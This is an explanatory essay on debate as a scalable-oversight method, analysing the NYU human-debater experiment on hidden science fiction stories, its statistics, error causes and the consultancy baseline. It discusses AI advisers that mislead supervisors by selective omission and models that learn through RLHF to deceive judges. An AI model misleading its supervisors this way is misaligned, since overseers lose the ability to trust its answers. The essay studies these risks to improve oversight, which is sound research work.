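# What human debates over hidden passages show about debate between AI systems

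## The proposal, the experiment and the inference between them

In AI safety research, debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers a person cannot check unaided. Two equally informed AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which to believe. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Michael, Mahdi and colleagues at New York University tried it with people in all three roles and reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that debate helped judges find the truth. Researchers often cite that result as evidence that debate could help people supervise machines that know more than they do. In the main experiment, however, students argued about science fiction stories, so extending the result to AI systems requires many further assumptions.

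### The supervision problem

Developers shape AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the assistant then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This depends on people recognizing good answers. If they cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training rewards answers that sound true.

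Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They can judge but not perform others, such as a robot's backflip. In a third group, they cannot judge the result either, because it is too hard to understand or its flaw is too subtle to notice. Ajeya Cotra gave an everyday example in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). GPT-3, a language model of the time, had learned from so much medical text that it could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it tended to imitate a random internet user. The problem was how someone who understood less medicine than the model could get its best advice and know they had succeeded.

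Methods for dealing with this situation are called scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The problem is still open. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) states that, for trainers, human labels are expensive and labels from other models can be brittle or open to exploitation.

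### The 2018 proposal

In the debate game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks as the winner the agent who gave the most true and useful information, and the other agent loses. The agents learn through self-play, in which copies of one model argue against each other and learn from who wins, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go. After training, the model can give its answer without a debate.

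The scheme depends on the assumption that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a liar will usually lose to an equally capable opponent, and a system that learns to win will learn to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues presented this assumption as a hypothesis that might hold in some settings and not in others.

In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point but can weigh both after hearing them. The judge never hears about the beaches or Alaska's mild summers. Because each agent has chosen the strongest reply it could find, the single line of argument the judge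 hears is evidence about all the lines left out. Similarly, an amateur who cannot assess professionals' individual Go moves can still guess from the final score of a game who the better player is.

Irving and colleagues supported the intuition with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. The analogy replaces the human judge with a procedure *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Working alone, *H* can answer the questions in the class called P. If one system may give *H* a supporting argument *x* to check, *H* can answer questions of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), which make up the class NP. Adding an opponent changes the formula to ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), which means that there is an argument *x* that the judge will accept whatever reply *y*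 the opponent gives. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If both sides play perfectly and the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

A counting problem shows how the opponent does this. Suppose that one debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers lie below an enormous number *x*, and how many lie below *x*/2. If her total is false, her count for at least one half of the range must also be false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice must then split that half and give new counts, and the two repeat this until a single number is in dispute. The judge tests whether that number is prime. This lets the judge catch a false total with only some addition and one easy check, despite being unable to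 count the primes.

People are not polynomial-time procedures, and Irving and colleagues listed many ways the analogy could fail. Judges may believe whatever fits their existing opinions. They may fail to follow a long debate even when they could check each step in isolation. Training a system to be as convincing as possible also seems uncomfortably close to training it to deceive. Irving and colleagues wrote that experiments are needed to find out whether people judge well enough.

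### Why researchers use stand-ins

Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, which makes it hard to test, because an experimenter who cannot check the answer cannot tell whether the judge got it right. Irving and Askell describe this difficulty in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) and propose starting in domains where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. A more practical obstacle was that the AI systems of 2018 could not hold a serious argument in ordinary language and were weaker than people at most things.

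In their first test, Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more information than the judge, replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small image classifier. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels picked at random. When the debaters picked the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The experiment assigned the debaters their sides, whereas in the proposal the agents choose their own answers and neither has to lie.

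Irving and Askell then suggested replacing the AI debaters with people, so that researchers could study the human side of the problem without waiting for better machines. They also described what makes a good test question. The experimenter knows the answer, the false answer is plausible, and the debaters know more than the judge. The judge can check at least some facts, but a complete proof is too long to fit into the debate, since otherwise one side could write it out.

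Cotra generalized this kind of study and named it "sandwiching". The model's ability at some task falls between that of two groups of people. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without help from the more capable group, the experts. For example, people who cannot code might supervise a programming model, or people who speak only English a translation model. In Bowman and colleagues' version, the experts take part only at the end of each round, when they assess how well the non-experts did. If a dataset already has reliable answer labels, those can replace the experts.

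The design lets researchers make mistakes and find out about them, which may not be possible in the real situation. Cotra openly acknowledged that its relevance to that situation depends on an extrapolation. She assumed at the outset that techniques which help less capable people match more capable ones have a good chance of still working once models surpass the best humans. She saw no particular reason for them to stop working at that point.

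### The New York University experiment

The questions in the New York University study came from QuALITY, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues introduced in *QuALITY* (2021). It holds 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), many of them old science fiction stories. The question writers read each text in full. Other workers then had 45 seconds per question, enough to skim the text or search it for a phrase. On about half of the questions, most of these workers answered wrong, and those questions make up the hard subset. On a sample of the hard questions, the majority answer of three readers with unlimited time was right 89.1% of the time.

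The simplest baseline for testing whether debate helps is direct answering, in which the judge picks an answer without help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses two forms of it for questions about a text. The judge's accuracy without the text shows how far guesswork and background knowledge go, and accuracy with the text shows how much full information helps.

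Michael and colleagues introduced a different comparison, called consultancy. The judge questions a single adviser, the consultant, who argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, with one persuasive source that the judge has no reason to trust and nobody to contradict it. The judge is also in the same position as a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*.

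In the experiment, two people who had read a story argued for rival answers to a question about it, one correct and one incorrect. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotes from the story, which the system verified as exact. Most participants were undergraduates from the university's competitive debate team. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

### The inference in six steps

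Michael and colleagues concluded cautiously that if judges come close to expert accuracy in this setting, debate could potentially help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Samuel Bowman, one of the team, went a little further in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), a talk that also covered early work with AI debaters. His main conclusion was that debate seems to give AI systems an incentive to help people answer questions they could not have answered otherwise. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) cite the result more narrowly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, saying that debate beats consultancy when the debaters can read a source text and the judge cannot.

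Getting from the 84% to a claim about supervising AI requires six assumptions. Each builds on the earlier ones and widens the claim they support.

1. Debate helped the judges in the experiment. This is a claim about some twenty people and a set of stories. If it holds, and if the presence of an opponent explains the difference from consultancy, then these judges were better off hearing two informed people disagree than questioning one of them alone.

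2. A hidden text resembles greater expertise. The debaters' advantage was that they had read the story, which the judge could have understood perfectly well if allowed to read it. An AI system might also be able to reason about things that the judge cannot follow even with everything in view. If the hidden text is a fair model of that advantage too, the finding extends to a layperson listening to two physicists.

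3. Skilled people argue as capable AI debaters would. Michael and colleagues used human debaters explicitly as a proxy for powerful future systems, and OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists*, a web summary of Irving and Askell's paper, likewise holds that lessons from human debaters carry over to machines. The resemblance has to cover lying as well as honest argument. Irving and Askell warned that honesty might win in an experiment only because nobody had practiced enough to find the lie that works. If the students argued about as well on both sides as a capable model would, one could put models in their seats and expect similar verdicts.

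4. The judges resemble the people, or the models, who would supervise AI. Those in the experiment practiced for months and had no prior opinion about what happens in an obscure story. A developer might rely instead on contractors, on specialists with firm views or on a weaker AI model. Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it, so that it corrects the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and compounds the errors of those below. If the resemblance holds, the real supervisors are above the threposition that the experiment's judges occupied, and the measured accuracy is a reasonable forecast of theirs.

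5. Questions about stories resemble the questions that matter. A QuALITY question has an answer key and a text that settles it. Bowman's example of a question worth asking an AI system is which molecules might make good drug candidates against a new disease, and no passage exists to quote from in reply. If debate works as well there, people could use it where they have no other means of checking, which is where they need it.

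6. Accuracy in judging finished debates predicts what training on the verdicts would produce. In the 2018 proposal a verdict is a reward, and the system changes in response to it. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory promises accurate supervision only once training has converged, and that experiments without training measure a proxy for this. Someone who merely reads a debate before accepting an answer can do without this step. A developer who wants an honest model cannot. If the proxy is a good one, a format in which judges are right more often will also yield systems that tell the truth more often, even when nobody is judging them.

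## What the human-debater experiment found and how firmly

The claim that debate helped the judges is based on 250 verdicts from 2023, 154 on debates and 96 on consultancies. The figures of 84% and 74% come from the sessions in which people filled every role. Michael and colleagues also ran sessions with GPT-4 as debater and consultant, and debate had no advantage in those.

### Who took part and how a session ran

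Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were among the paper's seven authors, and three of those six also had competitive experience. The last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning.

The team started with the hard subset of QuALITY and kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. To avoid questions that a single quotation could settle, they then chose those that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context. Each question had four answer options, and the debaters argued over the correct one and the wrong one that readers had most often named as the best distractor. Because the stories were obscure fiction, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55% in 91% of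 debates. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

Each debate began with the judge reading the question and the two answers and giving a probability for each answer. The debaters, who were assigned sides at random, then wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B took turns. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, about 125 words, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. The judge could also write up to 750 characters per turn to ask questions, request a passage or tell a debater which point still needed proof. On each turn, the judge also gave new probabilities, which the debaters could see, and decided whether to continue.

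The researchers settled most of these rules in pilot sessions among themselves. Both debaters opened simultaneously so that neither could frame the dispute by speaking first, and so that the dishonest debater had to invent a story before hearing the honest debater's. The system held back each pair of speeches until both were in, because dishonest debaters often took longer and the delay could have given them away. In some pilot debates, the judge said nothing and the debaters decided when to stop. These often ended too early because honest debaters, who knew the story, overestimated how convincing they had been to a judge who didn't.

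In a consultancy, the judge saw the same two answers as in a debate. The consultant's limits were 1,500 characters with 500 of quotation, twice a debater's, so a round offered the judge the same amount of text in either format.

Under the 2018 proposal, a judge should always vote against a debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues relaxed this rule because honest debaters sometimes misread a story, and a judge cannot always tell whether a statement was a lie. They asked judges only to estimate which answer the question writer had marked as correct.

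### The scoring rule

The team scored each judge by the formula

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. A judge who continues twice and then puts 90% on the right answer scores −0.15 − 0.10, or about −0.25. A judge who continues twice and puts 90% on the wrong answer has left 10% for the right one and scores about −3.42. Someone who declares a coin flip at the start, without hearing any argument, scores exactly −1.

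Because the score is logarithmic, judges maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, whatever it is. Suppose a judge believes that one answer is 70% likely. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of −0.88 before the deduction for continuing. Reporting 99% gives −2.00, because the judge has a 30% chance of losing 6.64 points.

The scoring penalized judges for each extra round because debaters might otherwise end up quoting the whole story, and the judge would then know as much as they did. The penalty was small enough that a judge at 90% confidence gains from another round if it raises that confidence by even two percentage points. Debaters were scored on the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer. They were not penalized for length, since that would have given a losing debater a reason to lose quickly. The scores did not affect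 the judges' pay, which was hourly, but participants competed for places on leaderboards.

### What the judges achieved

| | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 154 | 96 |
| Correct | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Characters written per round (limit 1,500) | 1,319 | 1,004 |
| Characters newly quoted per round (limit 500) | 362 | 402 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |
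| Calibration error of final verdicts | 0.11 | 0.17 |

No judge could have reached 100% accuracy, because some of the questions were faulty. Michael and colleagues asked the debaters after each session whether the official answer was correct, and used their responses to estimate a ceiling. Debaters called the official answer wrong or probably wrong about 3% of the time, and fully arguable 10% of the time. If judges get half of the arguable questions right, the ceiling is about 92.5%, which is 8.5 points above their accuracy with debate. The true ceiling may be higher, since a judge can guess what a careless question writer had in mind. For example, one question asked for the specialties of two doctors, and the judge leaned toward the official answer even though both options were wrong.

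The paper's abstract describes debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, a figure that compares the number of rounds. Two debaters used more of their allowance in each round than one consultant did, so the averages imply that a debate contained almost nine-tenths as much text as a consultancy. Debates contained 39% less quoted evidence, a larger reduction than in total text.

Most of the judges' errors with consultants came from dishonest ones, who persuaded the judge 40% of the time. If consultants defended each side equally often, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest, slightly more often than in debates. An opponent therefore helped the judge mainly when the consultant would have been lying.

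Michael and colleagues chose a pair of transcripts to illustrate this. The question was why Pashkov, a Soviet spy, had sold small arms to two Cuban agents. The correct answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. In the debate, the honest debater quoted a report that the Cubans blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them. When the judge asked how he had framed them, the debater quoted the line in which Pashkov plants an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge gave the correct answer a 99% probability.

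In the consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer and kept returning to Pashkov's remark that he favored "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge asked what evidence someone on the other side would use. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans had been arrested, called the case for the other answer a tough sell, and left out the planted invoice. After eleven speeches, the judge gave the wrong answer a 60% probability but noted that evidence might be hidden.

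Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely in debates than in consultancies. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts sorted by stated confidence. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in both formats. When judges of debates claimed at least 95% confidence, they were right only 88% of the time.

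This overconfidence explains why the average scores look so poor beside the accuracies. A judge who was right 84% of the time and always said "84%" would average −0.63 before the penalty for continuing. The actual average in debates was −0.89, because the logarithmic rule heavily penalized a few confident mistakes. In consultancies the average was −1.24, so judges would have scored better on average by giving each answer 50% and stopping at the start. The consultancies' 74% accuracy is still much better than chance for a supervisor who only needs a yes or no, but for one who acts on stated confidence, these consultancies were worse than having none.

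### How much weight the difference can bear

The paper reports a p-value of 0.04 for the difference between 84% and 74%. If the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one experiment out of 25. Michael and colleagues give no interval for the size of the gap, but a rough one follows from the counts. The percentages correspond to 130 correct verdicts out of 154 and 71 out of 96. The gap is then 10.5 points, and its standard error is

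√(0.844 × 0.156 / 154 + 0.740 × 0.260 / 96) ≈ 0.053

or 5.3 points. A 95% interval therefore runs from about 0 to 21 points. This is a back-of-the-envelope calculation and not a figure from the paper. By the same kind of arithmetic, if one of the 25 mistaken consultancy judges had decided the other way, the p-value would have risen to about 0.07. The estimated gap would still have been more than nine points, so the finding would not have vanished. But the data are compatible both with an opponent who makes almost no difference and with one who prevents most of the errors.

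These calculations treat the verdicts as independent, but they were not. The team drew several questions from each story to save reading time, sometimes ran the same question more than once, and relied on the same few people throughout. If the story largely determined the outcome, verdicts would vary less within a story than overall. Michael and colleagues found little sign of this. The variance within stories was 0.15 for debates, against 0.13 overall, and 0.19 for consultancies, against 0.20 overall. With only two or three verdicts per story, however, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

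Differences between judges were a more serious concern. The two best judges made no mistakes in their combined 36 debates, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. If the better judges happened to see more debates than consultancies, debate would look better than it is. The authors therefore fitted a mixed-effects logistic model, which gives each judge a personal level of skill, lets that skill vary by format, and estimates how much the format matters for a typical judge. The estimated log-odds of a correct verdict were 1.8 for debate and 0.7 lower for consultancy, or probabilities of about 86% and 75%, so the gap hardly changed. The p-value for the difference was 0.0487, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

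The model does not adjust for who was debating or how much practice they had. Data collection began in February 2023, but the team only developed the consultancy format in June, and people joined and left in between. When regular feedback sessions started, participants had plenty of experience with debates but were still learning how consultancies worked. Inexperienced judges would make consultancy look worse than it is, while inexperienced liars would make it look better, and it is hard to say which effect was larger. Both groups received coaching in the feedback sessions. Judges learned to ask for the text around a quotation, or to confront the consultant with their own theory of the story. Consultants learned that a dishonest consultant could simply deny that the story contained any evidence for the other answer. Randomly assigning sessions to the two formats from the start would have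 avoided the problem. The authors say they didn't do this because engineering time, people's availability and their own foresight were limited.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites two later experiments with language models as debaters, and in both, judges were also less accurate with a consultant who was wrong half the time than with a debate. Debate therefore probably helped the New York judges more than consultancy did. The best estimate of the difference is ten points, but it is imprecise.

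### Where the verdicts went wrong

Michael and colleagues read every transcript that ended in a wrong verdict and labeled the causes by hand, often giving one transcript several labels. The published percentages are consistent with 24 wrong verdicts on debates and 25 on consultancies. These totals give the following counts for the main causes.

| Cause | Debates (24 wrong) | Consultancies (25 wrong) |
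|---|---|---|
| Honest side made poor use of the evidence | 11 (46%) | 5 (20%) |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 (38%) | 5 (20%) |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition | 7 (29%) | 6 (24%) |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) |
| Honest side did not respond to the opponent | 5 (21%) | 0 |
| Judge misread the question | 4 (17%) | 1 (4%) |
| Question was faulty | 3 (13%) | 1 (4%) |
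| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | not applicable | 13 (52%) |

In the largest group of debate errors, the honest debater failed to present helpful evidence from the story when it was needed. The authors find this encouraging, since a more skilled debater would have found the passage, but they acknowledge that a more skilled dishonest debater would also have found better lies. The errors show that honest debaters had room to improve, but not whether they would gain more than dishonest debaters if both became more skilled.

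Some of the other errors look easy to prevent. Six judges stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other, and two stopped right after changing their minds. One of those two stopped in the first round, explaining that there was "likely to be no follow up". A rule requiring one more round would deal with both problems. The small charge for continuing is very unlikely to explain these decisions, and the authors suspect that judges were saving their own time and effort. People paid to supervise AI systems would be tempted to do the same.

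Debaters arguing for the correct answer sometimes lost because they said something false. In one debate over a story about a spy who dances for an enemy officer, the debater with the correct answer lied about a killing. The opponent challenged the lie, and the judge put 99% on the wrong answer. Without being told to, judges had come to treat an exposed lie as nearly decisive. This norm discourages lying, but it misled the judge here.

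The main problem in consultancies was evidence that the judge never saw. It accounts for 13 of the 25 errors, and about two-thirds of the successful deceptions, since dishonest consultants must be responsible for roughly 19 of the errors. Judges could sometimes overcome the problem by persistent questioning. In a story about people who have their bodies altered to work on other planets, a consultant argued that the main benefit was superhuman powers. The judge noticed from the position numbers on the quotes that the consultant was skipping parts of a paragraph, and asked for the missing pieces one by one. They showed that hardly anyone wanted the procedure and that a law offered it to convicts in exchange for shorter sentences. After nine speeches, the judge chose the correct answer with 90% confidence. Michael and colleagues call this outcome atypical, and they expect such questioning to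 get harder as the amount of evidence grows and consultants become more skilled.

They conclude from the two patterns that greater skill should make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. This hypothesis is reasonable, but 24 and 25 cases are very few. Poor use of evidence was involved in 11 of the 24 debate errors, so the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 65%. The labels also depend on judgment. To say that an honest debater used the evidence poorly, someone has to imagine a better argument and decide that it would have worked, and the people deciding had taken part in the experiment.

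### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Several researchers think consultancy is too easy to beat, in which case even a precise gap of ten points would mean little. Kenton and colleagues, who also found debate ahead of consultancy, warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that the finding shows little more than the obvious point that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They consider this worth confirming, but of little help in finding the best method of supervision.

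Direct answering would not have been a better comparison in this experiment, because a judge who has not read the story and hears from nobody can only guess, and almost any help would look impressive next to that. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that whenever the text is hidden, a judge with no help has less information as well as less assistance, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

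Michael and colleagues made the consultant lie because they wanted a worst case of RLHF, in which a model may learn to mislead people without being asked to. Assigning the consultant the wrong answer makes that failure explicit, so researchers can measure its effect on a judge. They note that a model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half the time.

The even split also serves a statistical purpose. Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) argues that researchers should let the consultant choose a side. In a discussion of the post, Julian Michael, the first author of the New York paper, replied that nobody intended to use 50/50 consultancy in practice. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by always agreeing, without supervising anything, and a better method could raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Starting both formats from even odds makes their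 accuracies comparable and a difference easier to detect.

How far this answers the objection depends on what the comparison is for. If the aim is to train honest systems, the frequency of lies in the experiment matters less than how well lying is rewarded. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the reward an agent gets for defending the true answer minus the reward for defending the false one. They use logarithmic or squared scores, but we can calculate a cruder version from the human results by counting only who persuaded the judge. Honest consultants succeeded about 88% of the time and dishonest ones 40%, a difference of 48 points. For debaters, the rates were 84% and 16%, a difference of 68 points. Honesty therefore had a larger advantage in debate, whatever share of real advisers would lie. This only restates the original accuracy gap, with the same statistical uncertainty,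 but it suggests that the even split is less arbitrary than it looks.

How often an adviser lies matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to accept the advice. If judges' accuracy stayed at the estimated 88% with an honest consultant and 60% with a dishonest one, consultancy would match debate's accuracy once the consultant was honest about 86% of the time. But real judges would learn to trust an adviser with such a record, which could help them on most questions and hurt them badly on the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the 50/50 design cannot capture this. It gives researchers as many cases of bad advice as of good advice, which is useful for comparing the two, but it makes deference a losing strategy from the start. A supervisor of a capable AI system is more likely to face an adviser who is usually right, and to be tempted to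 stop checking.

The human experiment had no condition that could separate two ways an opponent might help the judge. A debate gives the judge a case for each answer, and it lets each debater expose the other's mistakes. The 2018 proposal depends on debaters exposing mistakes, but a judge might do better than in a consultancy simply from having both cases to compare.

Two of its authors later built such conditions with language models in every role. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared four arrangements, using QuALITY stories that the judge could not read.

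- With a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time.
- When the judge assessed a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the two assessments, accuracy was 72%.
- When the judge read both consultants' speeches side by side, though neither consultant had seen the other's, it was 75%.
- In a debate, where each side could read and answer the other's opening, it was 77%.

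Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate thus came from having a case for each answer, and the other two came from everything else that debate adds. The judge was as accurate on one-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply to the other, as on two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either the models did not meaningfully refute each other or the judge did not benefit when they did.

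The same may not be true of people. The models in that experiment were small, had two turns each and never heard from the judge, whereas the students could press a point for as long as the judge would listen. Michael and colleagues suspect that refutation did matter in their debates. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters but were still less useful to the judge, perhaps because a claim becomes more believable, without further proof, when an informed opponent fails to rebut it. The Pashkov debate is consistent with this. The winning side pointed out that the other's evidence came from earlier in the story, and the judge noted that the opponent had not contested it. But the judge may simply have needed to see the planted invoice, which a second consultant could also have quoted.

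Evidence from another kind of task suggests a larger role for refutation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which uses AI judges, reports a preliminary test on programming problems in which two consultants defended their own solutions without seeing each other's work. Adding the second consultant made no detectable difference with the larger of two judges and made the smaller one significantly worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Neither one consultant nor two was a reliable substitute for a critic who checked the other side's work. However, the consultants were not assigned opposing answers, so both could defend wrong solutions. A straightforward test still missing for the human debates would have two students argue for opposite answers without reading each other's speeches, to see how much of the ten-point gap remains.

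## The hidden passage as a stand-in for greater expertise

The New York debaters had read a story that the judge had not. The second step of the inference treats this advantage as a fair model of the one a highly capable AI system would have over the people supervising it. The two advantages are similar in some ways, but the debaters' advantage leaves out aspects of the AI system's that may matter more.

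### How a hidden text creates a gap and how debate closes it

The stories averaged 27,700 characters, or about twenty minutes of reading. A debater reads the story, searches it for lines that favor the assigned answer and copies an excerpt into a speech. The software verifies the excerpt and highlights it in yellow, so the judge can be certain that highlighted lines come from the story, although the debaters' own claims may be false. A side panel lists the excerpts in story order, which lets the judge reconstruct events that the debaters presented out of sequence. Beyond that, the judge needs only ordinary reading skill to see what a line implies, notice when two lines conflict and ask what happened in between.

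The quotation limit stops the judge from reading the whole story, since a round can reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. Michael and colleagues report that the human debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average, and the consultancies 5.8%. For an average story, 3.5% is about 970 characters, the length of a long paragraph. The researchers conclude that judges relied on their exchange with the debaters and did not read enough excerpts to understand large parts of the story. They consider this promising for questions that draw on far more material than a judge could read.

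Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the experiment with language models as debaters and used a formula for how much of the gap a method closes:

(accuracy with the method − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with the full text − accuracy with no help)

For a rough estimate from the New York results, we can assume that a judge with no help is right half the time and that a judge with the full text reaches the estimated ceiling of 92.5%. Debate then closed (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50), or 80%, of the gap between these two judges, even though the debate judges saw less than 4% of the story. Consultancy closed 56%. Kenton and colleagues, using AI judges, also found that debate helped a judge who lacked the text, but that a judge who had the text did at least as well without a debate.

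How far this efficiency would carry over to larger bodies of knowledge depends on how concentrated the evidence is. Pang and colleagues asked people who had read the QuALITY texts in full how much of the text each question required. For hard questions, 19% of the answers were "only a sentence or two", 55% were at least a long paragraph or two, and 26% were at least a third of the text. Readers often disagreed, so the percentages are rough. Still, they suggest that the evidence for many questions would fit on a page but was hard to find. If so, debaters who quote 3.5% of a story may be quoting much of the relevant evidence.

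Debate would stay this efficient with a thousand times as much text only if the relevant evidence stayed equally compact. A planted invoice can settle who framed whom, no matter how many documents surround it. But suppose the question is whether a drug is safe, and several hundred trials each give weak evidence one way or the other. Both sides could fill every speech with accurate quotations, and the judge would still not know which way the evidence leans overall.

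### Missing facts and missing ability

In an information gap, the debaters have facts that the judge lacks but could understand if shown them. In an ability gap, the debaters can reason about material that the judge cannot fully follow even after seeing all of it. Debate has to work very differently in the two situations, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose that a city closes a new footbridge because one of its bearings has cracked, and a council member must decide whether the contractor knew about the crack before the opening. The evidence is somewhere in 40,000 emails, all of which two investigators have read. One says that the contractor knew, and quotes a message from a site engineer about a hairline crack in bearing 7. The other quotes an inspection report from the following week that found no defects. The first then quotes the report's list of the bearings examined, which does not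 include bearing 7. The council member could hardly have found these lines herself, but she understands each one as soon as she sees it. An information gap separates her from the investigators, and the three short quotations have nearly closed it.

The same council member must then decide whether the repaired bridge will sway dangerously when a crowd crosses it. She has all the drawings, measurements and calculations from both sides. One engineer says that the dampers absorb more energy than the walkers add. The other objects that this calculation treats the walkers as independent, when people on a moving deck tend to fall into step with it and make it sway more. The first agrees that this happens, but says it takes a larger crowd than this bridge can hold. The council member can confirm that every number they mention is in the documents, but she cannot tell whether the formula for the critical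 crowd size applies to this bridge, and rereading the documents will not help. To close this ability gap, the engineers would have to break their disagreement into steps that she can judge, which may not be possible.

Giving the judge everything the debaters have, along with plenty of time, can distinguish a gap in information from a gap in ability. If the judge then does as well as the debaters, only information was missing. QuALITY readers with unlimited time answered about nine in ten of even the hard questions correctly. They were online workers who had passed a qualification test but had no special knowledge of the stories. The New York judges therefore lacked access to the passage, not competence. There could also be no systematic difference in ability between debaters and judges, because the same nineteen people took turns in both roles.

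The formula for the share of the gap closed also relies on the assumption that the judge lacks only information, because its upper reference point is a judge with the full text. In the dispute about swaying, the council member already has the full text, so the two reference points are the same and the formula divides by zero.

The hidden story captures some features of greater expertise. An AI system that has absorbed a large technical literature knows far more than it can put into a conversation, so it has to select, and the listener has to rely on its selection. Such an adviser can mislead just by leaving things out, and in New York this was the most common cause of wrong verdicts in consultancies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long research plan from Google DeepMind, gives a realistic example with the same structure. An AI system drafts a contract of several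 thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. A second system then points to a possible flaw in a few lines, and a person can quickly judge whether it is real. A hidden passage is a good model of this situation as long as someone who reads those lines can see the flaw.

The same plan acknowledges that hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning intact, whereas future AI systems are likely to surpass their supervisors in reasoning and persuasiveness too. Michael and colleagues likewise list their "limited notion of expertise gap" as a limitation and say it is unclear how their result would generalize to gaps in reasoning and persuasiveness. Kenton and colleagues call the judge's handicap artificial and think the gap in an experiment should come from differences in several capabilities, which in the long run are likely to include mathematics, logic and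 creativity. Carro and colleagues avoided hidden texts for a similar reason and instead chose debaters that outperform the judges on general benchmarks.

A story is also unusually easy to become an expert on. A debater learns everything relevant in twenty minutes, and every line is in plain language. Much of a physicist's advantage over a layperson comes from concepts that take years to learn, and a judge who lacks them may not understand a sentence quoted from a physics paper. Some expert knowledge, such as a practiced clinician's intuition, may not be quotable at all.

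Researchers had practical reasons to start with hidden texts. The obvious alternative is to have a weaker model judge debates between strong models. The Google DeepMind plan warns that such a judge may be too weak to reason about the arguments, which would make its verdicts very noisy. Its weaknesses may also differ from those of a person facing a superhuman system. Khan and colleagues add that a judge who can see all the material may ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge, whereas hiding the text makes the judge rely on the debaters. Hiding the text also let Khan and colleagues use the best available model as the judge.

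These are good reasons to choose an experiment that can detect an effect, but they also mean the conditions favored debate, because the judge had no other information to rely on. Two earlier experiments tested debate with judges who had some access to the text.

### When judges could skim the story

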